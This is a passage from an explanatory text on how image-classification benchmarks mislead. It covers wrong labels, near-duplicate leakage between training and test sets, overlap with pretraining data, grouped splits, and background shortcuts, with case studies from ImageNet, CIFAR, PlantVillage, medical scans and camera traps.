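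New labels can be wrong too. In ImageNet's validation set, 57% of the images had been checked by more than one earlier study, but when Kisel and colleagues compared the results in 2024, the studies agreed fully on only 33% of the set. For the 2026 labels, they had reviewers recheck the images whose new labels did not include the original one. The reviewers saw the original label, the new labels, GPT-4o's answers and SigLIP 2's answers in random order, without knowing the source of each.

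Where GPT-4o disagreed with the first-pass labels, the reviewers adopted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time (52.6% of images with one first-pass label and 49.5% of those with several). In the single-label cases, they judged about half of the first-pass labels completely wrong. These were the most contentious images, so the error rate for the whole set should be much lower. The reviewers kept at least part of the first-pass labels and added nothing from GPT-4o in 31% of the single-label cases and 48% of the others. GPT-4o's disagreement was therefore a good reason to look at an image again, but a person still had to check its answer before it could safely replace the label.

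## Near-duplicate images in training and test sets

A fair test requires both correct labels and images that are new to the network. Dataset builders usually collect all their photographs before dividing them into training and test sets. If the collection contains copies of one photograph, or ten shots of the same tern on the same post, a random division will probably put some in each set.

Suppose that a share $t$ of the images goes into training at random, and that a test image has $m$ near-duplicates elsewhere in the collection. The probability that at least one of them is in the training set is

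$$1-(1-t)^m .$$

If 80% of the images are randomly assigned to the training set, a test photograph with one near-duplicate has an 80% chance of having that duplicate in the training set. The chance that at least one near-duplicate is in the training set rises to 96% for a photograph with two and more than 99.9% for one with five.

*Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) reports results for cheese photographs scraped from the web and split at random, with 70% used for training. In the test set, 60.5% of the images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set. A fine-tuned network named the right cheese for 43.8% of these images but only 28.7% of the other test images.

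Researchers can also create near-duplicates themselves. They often enlarge a small collection by adding flipped, rotated or recoloured versions of each picture. If they do this before dividing the images into training and test sets, versions of the same picture end up in both. *Conventional machine learning and deep learning in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging*, a review of brain-scan studies, calls this mistake a "late split".

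A network that has memorised its training labels can reuse them on near-duplicates in the test set. A near-duplicate usually has almost the same features as the matching training image, so the network tends to give it that image's label, whether or not it has learned anything about birds' bills or legs. Ordinary training makes this easier because it often includes cropping, shifting or recolouring the training images, so an edited copy in the test set may closely resemble a version that the network has already trained on.

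*Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017) describes a benchmark for naming people in photo albums, in which photographs taken in a row were split between the training and test sets. Finding the training picture with the most similar pixels and copying its label worked on this test, even though this method uses no learned features.

A network that has memorised copies of test images can score well on similar classes even if it cannot tell them apart in new photographs. For example, if it has memorised copies, with the same labels, of 60% of the test images of two tern species and guesses at random between the two on the rest, its expected accuracy on the pair is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

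### Finding the duplicates

A program can find identical images by comparing their pixels. Edited copies and repeated views take more work. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-100 and its sister collection CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes such as bird and truck. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The search went as follows:

1. They trained a small network on the training set, then used it to compute features for every image.
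2. They scaled each list of features to length 1 and found the nearest training image for every test image. At that length, the squared distance between two lists is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so ranking by distance and ranking by angle give the same order.
3. One person went through the pairs, closest first, with both pictures and their pixel-by-pixel difference on the screen.
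4. This person sorted the pairs into exact duplicates, near-duplicates (the same shot with different processing), very similar pictures (different shots that look alike at first glance) and different pictures.
5. The search stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row.

Manual inspection is essential because features alone produce many false alarms. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), a network built to detect copies flagged 1,195 pairs of training and test images, but a manual check confirmed only 15 overlapping test images.

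A first step that needs less computation is to compare perceptual hashes, short codes that summarise a picture's pattern of light and dark. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) used hashes to find 8,922 candidate pairs in a collection of brain scans. A stricter comparison of the pixels confirmed 5,786 of them.

Kisel and colleagues searched for near-duplicates in ImageNet by using DINOv2 features to find each image's five nearest neighbours. They set a loose cutoff to avoid missing real duplicates, then compared pixels to identify exact copies and reviewed the other candidates by hand. They divided the near-duplicates into edits, such as crops and mirror images, and similar views, which show the same object from slightly different angles.

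Similar views are the hardest near-duplicates to catch. Vasudevan and colleagues note that pictures from one photo shoot can look different enough for an automatic cutoff to miss them. In one example, a validation image labelled "Australian terrier" shows two dogs playing. All ten of its nearest neighbours in the training set show the same two dogs, each under one of two labels.

### How much CIFAR scores were inflated

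Barz and Denzler found that 891 of the CIFAR-100 test images had a duplicate in the training set and another 104 had one within the test set, together 10% of the test images. For CIFAR-10, the numbers were 286 and 39, or 3.3% in total. Most of the duplicates were edited versions of the same photo. Barz and Denzler suspect that the share is higher in CIFAR-100 because its classes are narrower, since it is harder to find hundreds of different pictures of maple trees than thousands of different pictures of birds.

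A ResNet-110 misclassified 26.1% of all CIFAR-100 test images, but only 2.9% of those with a duplicate in the training set. On CIFAR-10, it misclassified 5.3% of all test images and none of those with a duplicate.

Barz and Denzler then replaced every duplicate in the test sets with a new image from the same source and retested six networks. Average accuracy fell by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The networks made roughly a tenth more errors on each test set. Their ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and only two swapped places on CIFAR-10. The duplicates had raised all the scores by similar amounts, so they distorted the accuracy figures more than the comparisons between networks.

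A year earlier, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had reported about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 8% of its images. Recht and colleagues inspected ten neighbours of each test image instead of one, and counted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose. The number of duplicates therefore depends on how thorough the search is and how similar two images must be to count.

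To see how much the duplicates matter, let $d$ be the share of test images with a duplicate in training, $a_{\text{dup}}$ the accuracy on them and $a_{\text{rest}}$ the accuracy on the others. Overall accuracy is

$$a = d\,a_{\text{dup}} + (1-d)\,a_{\text{rest}} .$$

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the same team worked this out for a typical network with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If it classifies all the near-duplicates correctly, then

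$$a_{\text{rest}} = \frac{0.93 - 0.08 \times 1}{0.92} \approx 0.924 .$$

So the near-duplicates raised the score by only about 0.6 points. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$a - a_{\text{rest}} = d\,(a_{\text{dup}} - a_{\text{rest}}) .$$

Near-duplicates of training images raise the test score substantially only if the test set contains many of them and the network does much better on them than on new images. On an easy test, the network already gets most new images right, so remembering training images can raise the score only a little. It can raise the score much more when the classes are similar, because the network gets more new images wrong.

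### Copies with conflicting labels in ImageNet

Exact copies in ImageNet have the opposite effect. Of the 50,000 validation images, 797 also appear in the training set, and Vasudevan and colleagues found that all 797 have a different label there. They infer that ImageNet's builders removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. Many of these images show a dog that could be either of two breeds, or several objects that each have their own class.

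When a validation image has a near-duplicate in the training set under a different label, a model that remembers the training label is marked wrong. When Kisel and colleagues removed the 797 such images from the validation set, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. Removing duplicates within the validation set as well raised it to 86.57%, a total gain of about one point.

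Memorisation can't explain the whole gain. OpenCLIP did not train on ImageNet's labels, yet its accuracy also rose, from 84.61% to 85.27%, when the 797 images were left out. Many of these images could fairly have either label, so they are hard to score whatever the network has memorised.

Vasudevan and colleagues separated the two causes by removing the copies from the training set and retraining a ResNet-50. Its accuracy on the 797 images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. The 13-point gain suggests that the original network had memorised some of the conflicting labels. When any valid label counted as correct, the original network scored 80.1% on the copies that had such labels, so most of its answers were reasonable.

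Most near-duplicates in ImageNet have the same label in the training and validation sets, but removing them from the validation set barely changed accuracy. Kisel and colleagues found 269 validation images that matched 400 training images. Removing the 269 changed EfficientNetV2's accuracy from 85.56% to 85.59%. These images are only 0.5% of the validation set, so even if the network had classified all of them correctly, removing them would have lowered its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The search may also have missed many similar views.

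Near-duplicates can have a small effect on the overall score but a large effect on one class. In the planetarium class, 34 of the 50 validation images (68%) show the same building in Buenos Aires. The training set also has many images of this building, though it includes a wider range of planetariums. A network that recognised this building and no other planetarium would score 68% on the class.

The table applies the formula to four of these cases. The last column shows how far the duplicates moved the overall score.

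| Test | Share with a duplicate in training | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, typical network | 8% | 100% (assumed) | 92.4% | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 8.9% | 97.1% | 71.7% | +2.3 |
| Cheeses, random split | 60.5% | 43.8% | 28.7% | +9.1 |
| ImageNet, exact copies only, ResNet-50 | 1.6% | 26.9% | 76.8% | −0.8 |

Memory may not explain the whole difference in these comparisons. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the vision-language model CLIP, warns that duplicated images may differ from the rest in class or difficulty. Retraining without the copies, as Vasudevan and colleagues did, is a better check because the test images stay the same.

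### Few individuals and many photographs

Fine-grained collections are especially prone to this problem because they often contain many photographs of few individuals. For *Improving taxonomic resolution, biomass and abundance assessments of aquatic invertebrates*, researchers used an automatic imaging device to take 146,439 images of 743 insects from 14 species, or about 197 images per insect. A random split would almost certainly have put images of every insect in both the training and test sets, so the researchers tested their networks on specimens left out of training.

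Fergus points out that camera-trap bursts cause the same problem. *WildlifeReID-10k* (2024) combines datasets for recognising individual animals, where the classes are very similar. Only one existing dataset had a standard split that took account of how the photographs were taken, while the others had a random split or none.

One person may also have taken most of the pictures of a rare species, so iNat2017 keeps each person's photographs of a species on the same side of the split between training and test sets. *Going deeper in the automated identification of Herbarium specimens*, a study of pressed plants, does the same with each collector's specimens.

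The same problem occurs in medical imaging when scans from one patient appear in both the training and test sets. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) calculates that splitting a set of retinal scans image by image leaves 76–78% of the test scans sharing a patient with the training set. In the brain-scan collection mentioned above, 35.6% of the 1,600 images in the supplied test folder had a near-duplicate in the training folder. Of the 305 test images with patient records, 296 came from patients who also had scans in the training folder.

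*Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* measured the effect on another collection of retinal scans. One version had a 92% overlap between its training and test sets, and the network scored lower on a later version that had none. Earlier studies that split such scans image by image, or used the collection's original splits, all reported accuracy above 95%.

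*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, describes a test on lung scans from 110 patients. Accuracy was 81.3–83.1% when the researchers kept all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, and higher when they split the scans slice by slice. Neighbouring slices show almost the same anatomy, so a network can recognise the patient instead of the disease.

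*More slices, less truth* describes a similar pattern across published studies of medical images. Studies that tested on randomly chosen images usually reported more than 95% accuracy, while those that tested on images of patients who weren't in the training set reported 60–90%. The studies dealt with different diseases and datasets, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of how the test images were chosen.

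In DermaMNIST, a collection of skin photographs, 1,006 of 7,470 lesions (13.5%) appeared in more than one part of the split. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) provides a corrected version but warns against comparing scores on the two versions, because the corrected test set contains only some of the original images. The same caution applies to the retinal scans.

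Duplicates sometimes have little effect on measured accuracy. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) found that 94 of 1,612 test images (5.8%) had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Leaving those images out lowered the same classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 91.1%. By the formula above, the drop could not have exceeded about half a point. But the duplicates were unevenly spread across classes, making up 17.1% of the turtle images, while 14 of the 20 classes had none.

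### Overlap with pretraining data

Careful splitting only helps with images that the researchers control. A pretrained network may already have trained on the test photographs, because its pretraining images came from the same websites.

Lawrence and colleagues checked for overlap between BioCLIP 2's training data and RealBirdID, their 2026 bird benchmark. They searched the sources of BioCLIP 2's 214 million training images for the test images' photo numbers, observation numbers and web addresses. They found matches for 18,007 of the 31,885 answerable images, or about 56%, but for only 36 of the 3,253 unanswerable ones, which don't show enough to identify the species. Gu and colleagues had removed copies of their own test images when they built BioCLIP 2, but they couldn't remove RealBirdID's because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

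BioCLIP 2 named the species correctly for 41% of the answerable images, compared with 17% for the original BioCLIP. Lawrence and colleagues caution that the overlap may partly explain this result, and they left BioCLIP 2 out of their main comparison.

If BioCLIP 2 were no better than its predecessor on images that were new to it, it would score 17% on them and, by the formula, would need about 60% on the overlapping images to reach 41% overall. It could also score 41% on both groups, in which case the overlap would have made no difference. Only separate scores for the two groups could narrow this range.

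Earlier studies found that overlap between pretraining and test images had little effect on test scores. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) found near-duplicates of 5,536 ImageNet validation images, or 11%, in JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images. Removing such images from the test sets barely changed the scores. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reached the same conclusion for other networks and test sets. The CLIP paper found that overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

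But those results may not apply to BioCLIP 2. CLIP trained on whatever text accompanied an image on the web, and a caption such as "our holiday in Norway" doesn't name the species of tern in the picture. BioCLIP 2 trained on biological names, which are also the correct answers in the bird benchmark. A memorised photograph is much more useful on that benchmark if the network has also memorised the species name.

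### Grouped splits

The standard remedy is to group related images and assign each whole group to either training or testing. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of discarded computer hardware, does this with perceptual hashes. A program picks an ungrouped image, groups it with every other ungrouped image whose 64-bit hash differs from its own in at most six bits, and repeats until every image has a group. This generally keeps altered copies with their originals.

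The builders also measured the leakage rate, the share of test images with an image from the same group in the training set. It was 75% for a random split and zero for the grouped split.

Hashes miss pictures of the same object taken from different angles, so other projects also use photographs' metadata. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) groups web photographs by uploader, source page, burst and series of titles, as well as by visual similarity. Fergus recovered camera-trap events from filenames, for instance by grouping a camera's pictures into ten-minute blocks. *WildlifeReID-10k* groups undated animal pictures with similar features, on the assumption that photographs from one encounter look alike.

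How to group images when splitting them into training and test sets depends on where people will use the classifier. Keeping each patient's images in only one set tests whether a network works on new patients, but those patients may all come from hospitals that supplied training images. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that the training and test data for models that read tissue slides shared hospitals even more often than they shared cases. To show that a model works at a new hospital, researchers have to leave whole hospitals out of training.

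Grouping images by specimen also reduces the usable data, which is already scarce. The insect researchers wanted at least one specimen of every species in each of five test rounds, so they had to drop six species with fewer than five specimens. A species can't be tested this way if all its pictures show the same insect, even if there are hundreds of them.

Grouping near-duplicate images also cannot fix inconsistent labels. After *Scoring, Not Learning* grouped the cheese photographs, at most 0.9% of the test images still had a near-duplicate in the training set, but 5.7% belonged to groups in which the same or nearly the same photograph appeared under more than one cheese name. No classifier that uses only the image can match all of those labels.

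### Freshly collected tests

Even when related images are kept on the same side of a split, the test set still reflects how one team collected its pictures. *Towards Sustainable North American Wood Product Value Chains, Part I*, a study of lookalike hardwoods, therefore used two tests. The first kept all images of a wood specimen on one side of each split. The second used 1,209 images of 284 other specimens, taken by a different operator with another copy of the imaging device.

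Recht and colleagues collected a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images. They drew the images from the same source as the original, matched the mix of subjects within each class and followed the original labelling instructions. They also inspected each new image's ten nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10 and removed near-duplicates.

They also reshuffled the old training and test images into five new splits and retrained three networks on each. The table compares the results with accuracy on the new images.

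| Network | Original test set | Five reshuffled splits | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6% | 93.5–94.0% | 84.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7% | 96.0–96.5% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake | 97.1% | 97.2–97.4% | 93.0% |

Reshuffling gave almost the same scores as the original split because the images still came from the same collection. Scores dropped only on the new images, and near-duplicates can explain less than one point of that drop.

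Accuracy also fell on ImageNet, where the best network in the study went from 82.9% to 72.2% on a new set of 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder than the old ones, since choosing the easiest candidates brought accuracy back almost to its original level. But when nine graduate students labelled the most difficult images from the old and new CIFAR-10 sets, they did about equally well on each.

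If a network was pretrained on images from the web, new test images need to be checked against that pretraining collection as well as the benchmark's own training set. If nobody can search the collection, the safest test photographs are those taken after it was completed.

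## When a model learns the background instead of the object

A network can classify new photographs correctly by recognizing a familiar background. Suppose that in one collection, every picture of one tern species comes from a shingle beach and every picture of another comes from a rocky island. New photographs from the same two places will show the same difference, so a network can choose the right tern from the stones alone. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue like this, which predicts the label in the collected data but does not define the class.

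### Faint differences and easy cues

A dataset might contain equal numbers of photographs of two similar plants, A and B, with A on grass in 90% of its photographs and B on bare soil in 90% of its photographs. A rule that labels plants on grass as A and plants on soil as B would be right 90% of the time, both on the training images and on a test set from the same collection. In a meadow where both plants grow on grass and are equally common, the rule would label every plant as A and be right 50% of the time.

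Now let the leaves differ slightly as well. A notch on the leaf's edge points to the right species in 75% of the pictures, whatever the ground. The ideal classifier for this collection adds up the two pieces of evidence:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \pm\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \pm \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \pm 2.20 \pm 1.10 .$$

Each sign is plus if the cue points to A and minus if it points to B. The ground cue outweighs the leaf cue, so the leaf cue never changes the classifier's first choice.

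| Classifier | Test from the same collection | Meadow with both plants on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the ground only | 90% | 50% |
| Uses the leaf only | 75% | 75% |
| Uses both | 90% | 50% |

The leaf-only classifier scores lowest on the ordinary test, although it is the best of the three in the meadow. If the notch were right 95% of the time, its log-odds would be 2.94, enough to outweigh the ground, and the classifier that uses both cues would score 95% in both places. Backgrounds therefore reduce accuracy most when the visible difference between the classes is faint.

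Real networks may depend on the ground even more than this ideal classifier does, because their layers can lose a notch a few pixels wide, as happened with the eye-ring in the earlier example, but are unlikely to lose a large patch of green.

### The leaves of PlantVillage

The best-known case is PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 leaf photographs. Each of its 38 classes is either a crop with a particular disease, such as "tomato, late blight", or a healthy crop. The photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and took its picture outdoors.

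In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained networks on this collection. Their best network reached 99.35% accuracy on held-out images. Where they knew which pictures showed the same leaf, they kept those pictures together in either the training set or the test set. When they tested on two small sets of photographs from the web, with 121 and 119 images, accuracy fell to 31.4% and 31.7%, compared with 2.6% for random guessing.

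Shortcuts may not explain the whole fall, because the new photographs also showed leaves from other angles and in other light. But *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) showed that strong shortcuts were available. Noyan reduced every image to eight pixels, taken from the four corners and the middle of each side, where there is normally only background. From those pixels alone, a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, identified the right class for 49.0% of the test images. The same procedure on handwritten digits scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

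The 49% may be somewhat inflated, because Noyan split the images at random and photos of the same leaf on the same sheet of backing could be in both the training and test sets. The classes are also unequal in size. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) counts 5,507 images in the largest class, diseased orange leaves. A model that always gave that answer would score about 10%. Even against that baseline, 49% from eight pixels that show no leaf is a serious warning.

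Removing the background from the training pictures did not make the network work on photographs from elsewhere. When Mohanty and colleagues cut out the leaves, accuracy on PlantVillage itself fell by less than one point, but the network that scored 31.4% on the first set of web photographs had been trained on these cut-out leaves. Noyan's explanation is that the camera, the light and the photographer's habits affect the leaf as well as the background. He tried to show this by predicting the class from the picture's blurriness alone, and scored about the same with the background (11.7%) as without it (10.0%). Both scores are so close to the 10% from always naming the largest class that this part of his evidence is weak.

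### From the laboratory to the field

Newer networks have the same difficulty. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) took a network trained on PlantVillage and tested it on PlantDoc, a set of about 2,600 web photographs with cluttered backgrounds. They report the average F1 score over the classes. For each class, F1 combines the share of its images that the model finds with the share of the model's answers for that class that are right. Mooraj and colleagues used the same measure for a larger collection in which each image is tagged "laboratory" or "field". *Detection of Potato Plant Leaf Diseases using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) describes a much easier task, with only healthy leaves and two kinds of blight.

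| Study | Trained on | Same kind of image | Outside or field images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | PlantVillage, 38 classes | 99.35% accuracy | 31.4% and 31.7% accuracy |
| Nalwanga and colleagues | PlantVillage | 98.9% F1 | 11.5% F1 |
| Mooraj and colleagues | Laboratory images of many crops | 97.5% F1 | 6.3% F1 |
| *Detection of Potato Plant Leaf Diseases using Convolutional Neural Networks* | PlantVillage, 3 potato classes | 98.66% accuracy | 90.28% accuracy |

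The 6.3% makes the problem look worse than it is. Some of the diseases in Mooraj and colleagues' collection appear only in field images, and a network trained on laboratory images can't identify a disease missing from its training data. A fairer comparison is how well a network trained on both kinds of image does on the 12 classes with similar numbers of each. Its F1 was about 94% on laboratory images and 82% on field images. The potato result rests on 247 photographs, and with three possible answers, a network guessing at random would be right about a third of the time.

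*TinyCNN* (2026) links the drop from PlantVillage to PlantDoc more directly to backgrounds. It used heat maps of the image regions that most affected the network's answers, and found that failures coincided with a shift of those regions from the leaf to its surroundings. This fits the shortcut explanation but can't prove it, since the network might have responded to the surroundings because it detected no familiar features on the leaf.

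Training on a modest number of images from the target collection helps a great deal. When Nalwanga and colleagues trained a network on roughly 2,000 of PlantDoc's own images, it reached an F1 of 57.4% on the rest. The same kind of network had scored 11.5% when trained on about twenty times as many images from PlantVillage. The team also trained a network on about 134,000 images pooled from six collections, including PlantDoc's, and it scored only 37.9% on PlantDoc. The pooled network had more classes to choose from, which may account for some of the difference, but adding images from other collections clearly did not substitute for images like PlantDoc's.

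Adding images carelessly can even create a new shortcut. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, 28 of which had only laboratory images and 18 only field images. A network could rule out many wrong answers just by recognizing whether an image was taken in a laboratory or a field.

### Hiding and swapping the background

Tests on new photographs change everything at once. To isolate the background, researchers alter it and leave the object alone.

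In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) fine-tuned a network on 15 PlantVillage classes, then trained it further on equal shares of original photographs, leaves on plain black and leaves on blurred random noise. On 3,109 test photographs, it scored 98.97% with the original image, 96.62% with only the leaf and 23.58% with only the background.

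Always naming the largest class would score about 16%, so this network got little information from the backgrounds. Some of that information may have come from the leaf-shaped hole in each picture, which preserves the leaf's outline. Molhi and colleagues don't report these scores for the network before its extra training, so the experiment doesn't show how much the varied backgrounds helped. They also didn't test the network on photographs from a farm.

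Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, ran a broader test on the vision-language model CLIP. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the originals. A few classes lost almost nothing, while others lost more than 50 points. Some of the loss could come from the editing, which may distort an object or leave it looking pasted in.

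The same study also looked for the causes of CLIP's errors on ordinary, unedited ImageNet photographs:

1. A program groups the patches of an image into regions with similar features.
2. It blocks one region at a time and measures how much less the image then matches the class that CLIP had chosen.
3. If the most important regions lie mainly outside the object, the error counts as background-driven.
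4. If they lie on the object, a language model judges whether the right and wrong classes look alike.

The background caused only 9.1% of the errors, while 46.6% were confusions between similar classes. The background's share can be this small despite a 23.8-point loss because most ordinary photographs show an object in its usual setting, where the background supports the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP relied on the water to correctly classify a water ouzel, a small bird of fast streams, and an error count leaves out cases like this.

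The method may also miss backgrounds that lead the model to choose one similar class over another, because it explains one class's score at a time. Suppose a spotted coat adds 10 to the scores of both "cheetah" and "jaguar", and open grassland adds 1 to the score of "cheetah" alone. The heat map for "cheetah" will mostly highlight the coat, even though only the grass raises that score above the score for "jaguar". Backgrounds like this could explain some of the 46.6%.

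### Camera traps at new sites

A camera trap stays strapped to the same tree for months, so thousands of its pictures share a background. If one camera mostly records foxes and another mostly badgers, a model can learn to predict the animal from the background.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested for this problem with 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They chose sites in a single region so that the species would stay the same while the background changed. According to Fergus's summary, tests at the training sites greatly overstated accuracy at new ones, largely because the networks had relied on the repeated backgrounds. He also cites a later study of 47,279 Canadian images by Schneider and colleagues, whose best network scored 95.6% at the sites it had trained on and 68.7% at others.

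In most current systems, a detector first draws a box around the animal, and the classifier receives only the contents of the box. In a large comparison that Fergus cites, classifying these crops instead of whole images improved F1 by around 25%.

Fergus's own British classifier works this way, and it performed well at new sites. The version he built from the newer DeepFaune was right on 90.6% of his test images from the volunteer project. Some of the volunteers' sites had also supplied training pictures, so he separately scored the 1,850 images from 26 contributors with no known overlap. Accuracy on those was also 90.6%, though the figure is uncertain with so few contributors (95% interval 86.3% to 93.4%).

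Local training data improved recognition less here than in PlantDoc. The newer DeepFaune, without British fine-tuning, scored 91.4% on the full test and 89.9% on the new sites when Fergus accepted its broader names, such as "squirrel" for a grey squirrel. When he required the exact species, it scored 56.5% on the full test, compared with 90.6% for the British version. So fine-tuning mainly taught the model the names that British users need. A British wood at night is not very different from the French ones in DeepFaune's original training data.

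Backgrounds still caused one kind of error. The detector drew boxes in 848 of the 2,857 frames labeled empty in the reference data, and the classifier, which had no "empty" option, had to label each one as an animal. An earlier version most often chose "cat".

Models trained on fewer camera-trap images do worse. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) examines species recognition over time at 546 camera traps. According to Fergus, it found that general biological models such as BioCLIP 2 performed poorly at many sites and concluded that they still need adapting to each site. Only a small share of BioCLIP 2's training images came from camera traps.

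### A robot among the tomatoes

High accuracy on images from one field does not prove that a model will work in another. For *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues (2026) drove a robot with ten cameras along rows of tomatoes in North Carolina in July and August 2025. They trained two networks to distinguish early blight, late blight and Septoria leaf spot, three diseases with overlapping symptoms. Accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99.8%. The same two types of network scored 59.1% and 63.9% on PlantDoc, which has 27 classes, after training on PlantDoc's own images.

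The robot took a picture every 0.3 to 1 second, and Sapkota and colleagues divided the frames at random, so a test frame could show the same lesion as a training frame. They acknowledge that this probably raised the scores. In addition, all the late blight pictures came from one field, and all the pictures of the other two diseases came from another. A rule that recognised only the field, answering "late blight" in the first and "early blight" in the second, would have been right on 66% of the August test images.

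The errors are roughly what we would expect if the networks had used the field to identify the disease. On the August images, the better network found every case of late blight and mostly erred by mistaking Septoria leaf spot for early blight, which was in the same field. But those two diseases may also look more alike on a leaf. Training on the July images and testing on the August ones would not show which explanation is right, because each disease was in the same field in both months. That would require images of late blight from the field with the other two diseases, or images of one of those diseases from the late blight field.

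### The same recipe, different pictures

Moving a model to a new farm or forest is an obvious case of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on. Shifts also happen unintentionally. ImageNet's builders gathered its validation images with the same kind of search and the same checks as the training images, but up to three years later. Even so, Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class has mostly canoes in its training images and only kayaks in its validation images.

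Canoes and kayaks differ in shape, and so do their paddles. Canoeists usually kneel and use a short paddle with one blade, while kayakers sit and use a long one with two. ImageNet has no kayak class, so a network can score well on "canoe" by giving that answer for any small boat with a paddler in it, and its score doesn't show whether it can recognise a canoe. "Paddle" is a separate ImageNet class whose pictures often include the boats too, so the surrounding water doesn't help a network choose between "canoe" and "paddle".

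Nobody knows why the later search returned only kayaks. A test set can differ from the training set in ways its builders never chose, as it did here, and someone has to look at the pictures to find those differences.

### When context is fair evidence

Context is often good evidence, however, and naturalists routinely use it. A small brown bird bobbing on a rock in a torrent is probably a water ouzel, and an observer who ignored the torrent would make more mistakes. A classifier that ignores habitat loses useful information, which matters most for species that are hard to tell apart by eye.

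In the plant example, let $q$ be the share of plants that grow on their usual ground where people will use the classifier. A classifier that follows the ground identifies a share $q$ of the plants correctly, and one that uses only the leaf identifies 75%. Following the ground is therefore better when $q$ is above 0.75. In the collection $q$ is 0.9, but in the meadow it is 0.5, so using the leaf is better there.

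A small labelled sample of local photographs gives an estimate of $q$. The link between background and class is more likely to persist if it has a lasting cause, such as a species' need for running water. The grey sheet behind a PlantVillage leaf is useless as a cue in farmers' fields, because it isn't there.

Even a link that usually holds can be unsafe to rely on if people are looking for the exceptions. With $q$ at 0.9, the classifier that follows the ground is right 90% of the time, but it misnames every plant on the wrong ground. A botanist using it to check whether plant B was spreading from bare soil into meadows would find no sign of the spread. The contribution of context is easier to check and adjust when location is supplied as a separate input than when the network learns it from the background.

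### Crops, varied backgrounds and unseen sites

Cropping removes much of the scenery and is easy once a good detector exists. The effects of lighting, blur and the camera's colours remain, because they also change how the object looks. Fergus's crops include a margin of 20% of the box's longer side, so they also keep some of the background. Cropping removes helpful habitat cues along with misleading ones.

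Varying the backgrounds removes the shortcut. If a program pastes plants A and B equally often onto grass and soil, the ground no longer predicts the label, and its term in the log-odds is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. The ideal classifier then has to use the leaf. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 75% on the original test but rises from 50% to 75% in the meadow. A team that ran only the original test would discard the better classifier. In Molhi and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the original photographs fell only from 99.13% to 98.97%, presumably because the marks of disease on the leaves were already clear enough.

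Pasting a leaf onto a new background can't change the light that fell on the leaf. Noyan recommends dealing with such influences before taking any pictures, by holding them constant or randomising them. For PlantVillage, that would have meant photographing leaves from every class in each session, in random order and on the same backing. Researchers who collect their images from the web can't do this.

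Only a test at places that supplied no training images can show whether a remedy worked, and such a test requires each class to occur at more than one place. The number of places in the test also matters more than the number of pictures. The newer DeepFaune beat Fergus's first British model by 2.6 points on 20,212 images. The 95% interval for that lead was 1.8 to 3.3 points when Fergus resampled bursts of pictures, but −0.2 to 4.6 points, which includes zero, when he resampled contributors, who roughly correspond to sites. On the 26 contributors without overlap, the British model was ahead by 90.5% to 89.9%, a difference well within chance.

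## When the photograph does not show the difference

Varied backgrounds can make a network rely on the leaf to identify a plant, but the leaf in the picture may not show which plant it is. The unchanged car sold in both 2014 and 2015 is an extreme case, because nothing in a photograph of it reveals the model year. More often, a photograph gives some evidence of the class but not enough to determine it. Even the best possible classifier would then make some errors, and this remaining error is called the irreducible error.

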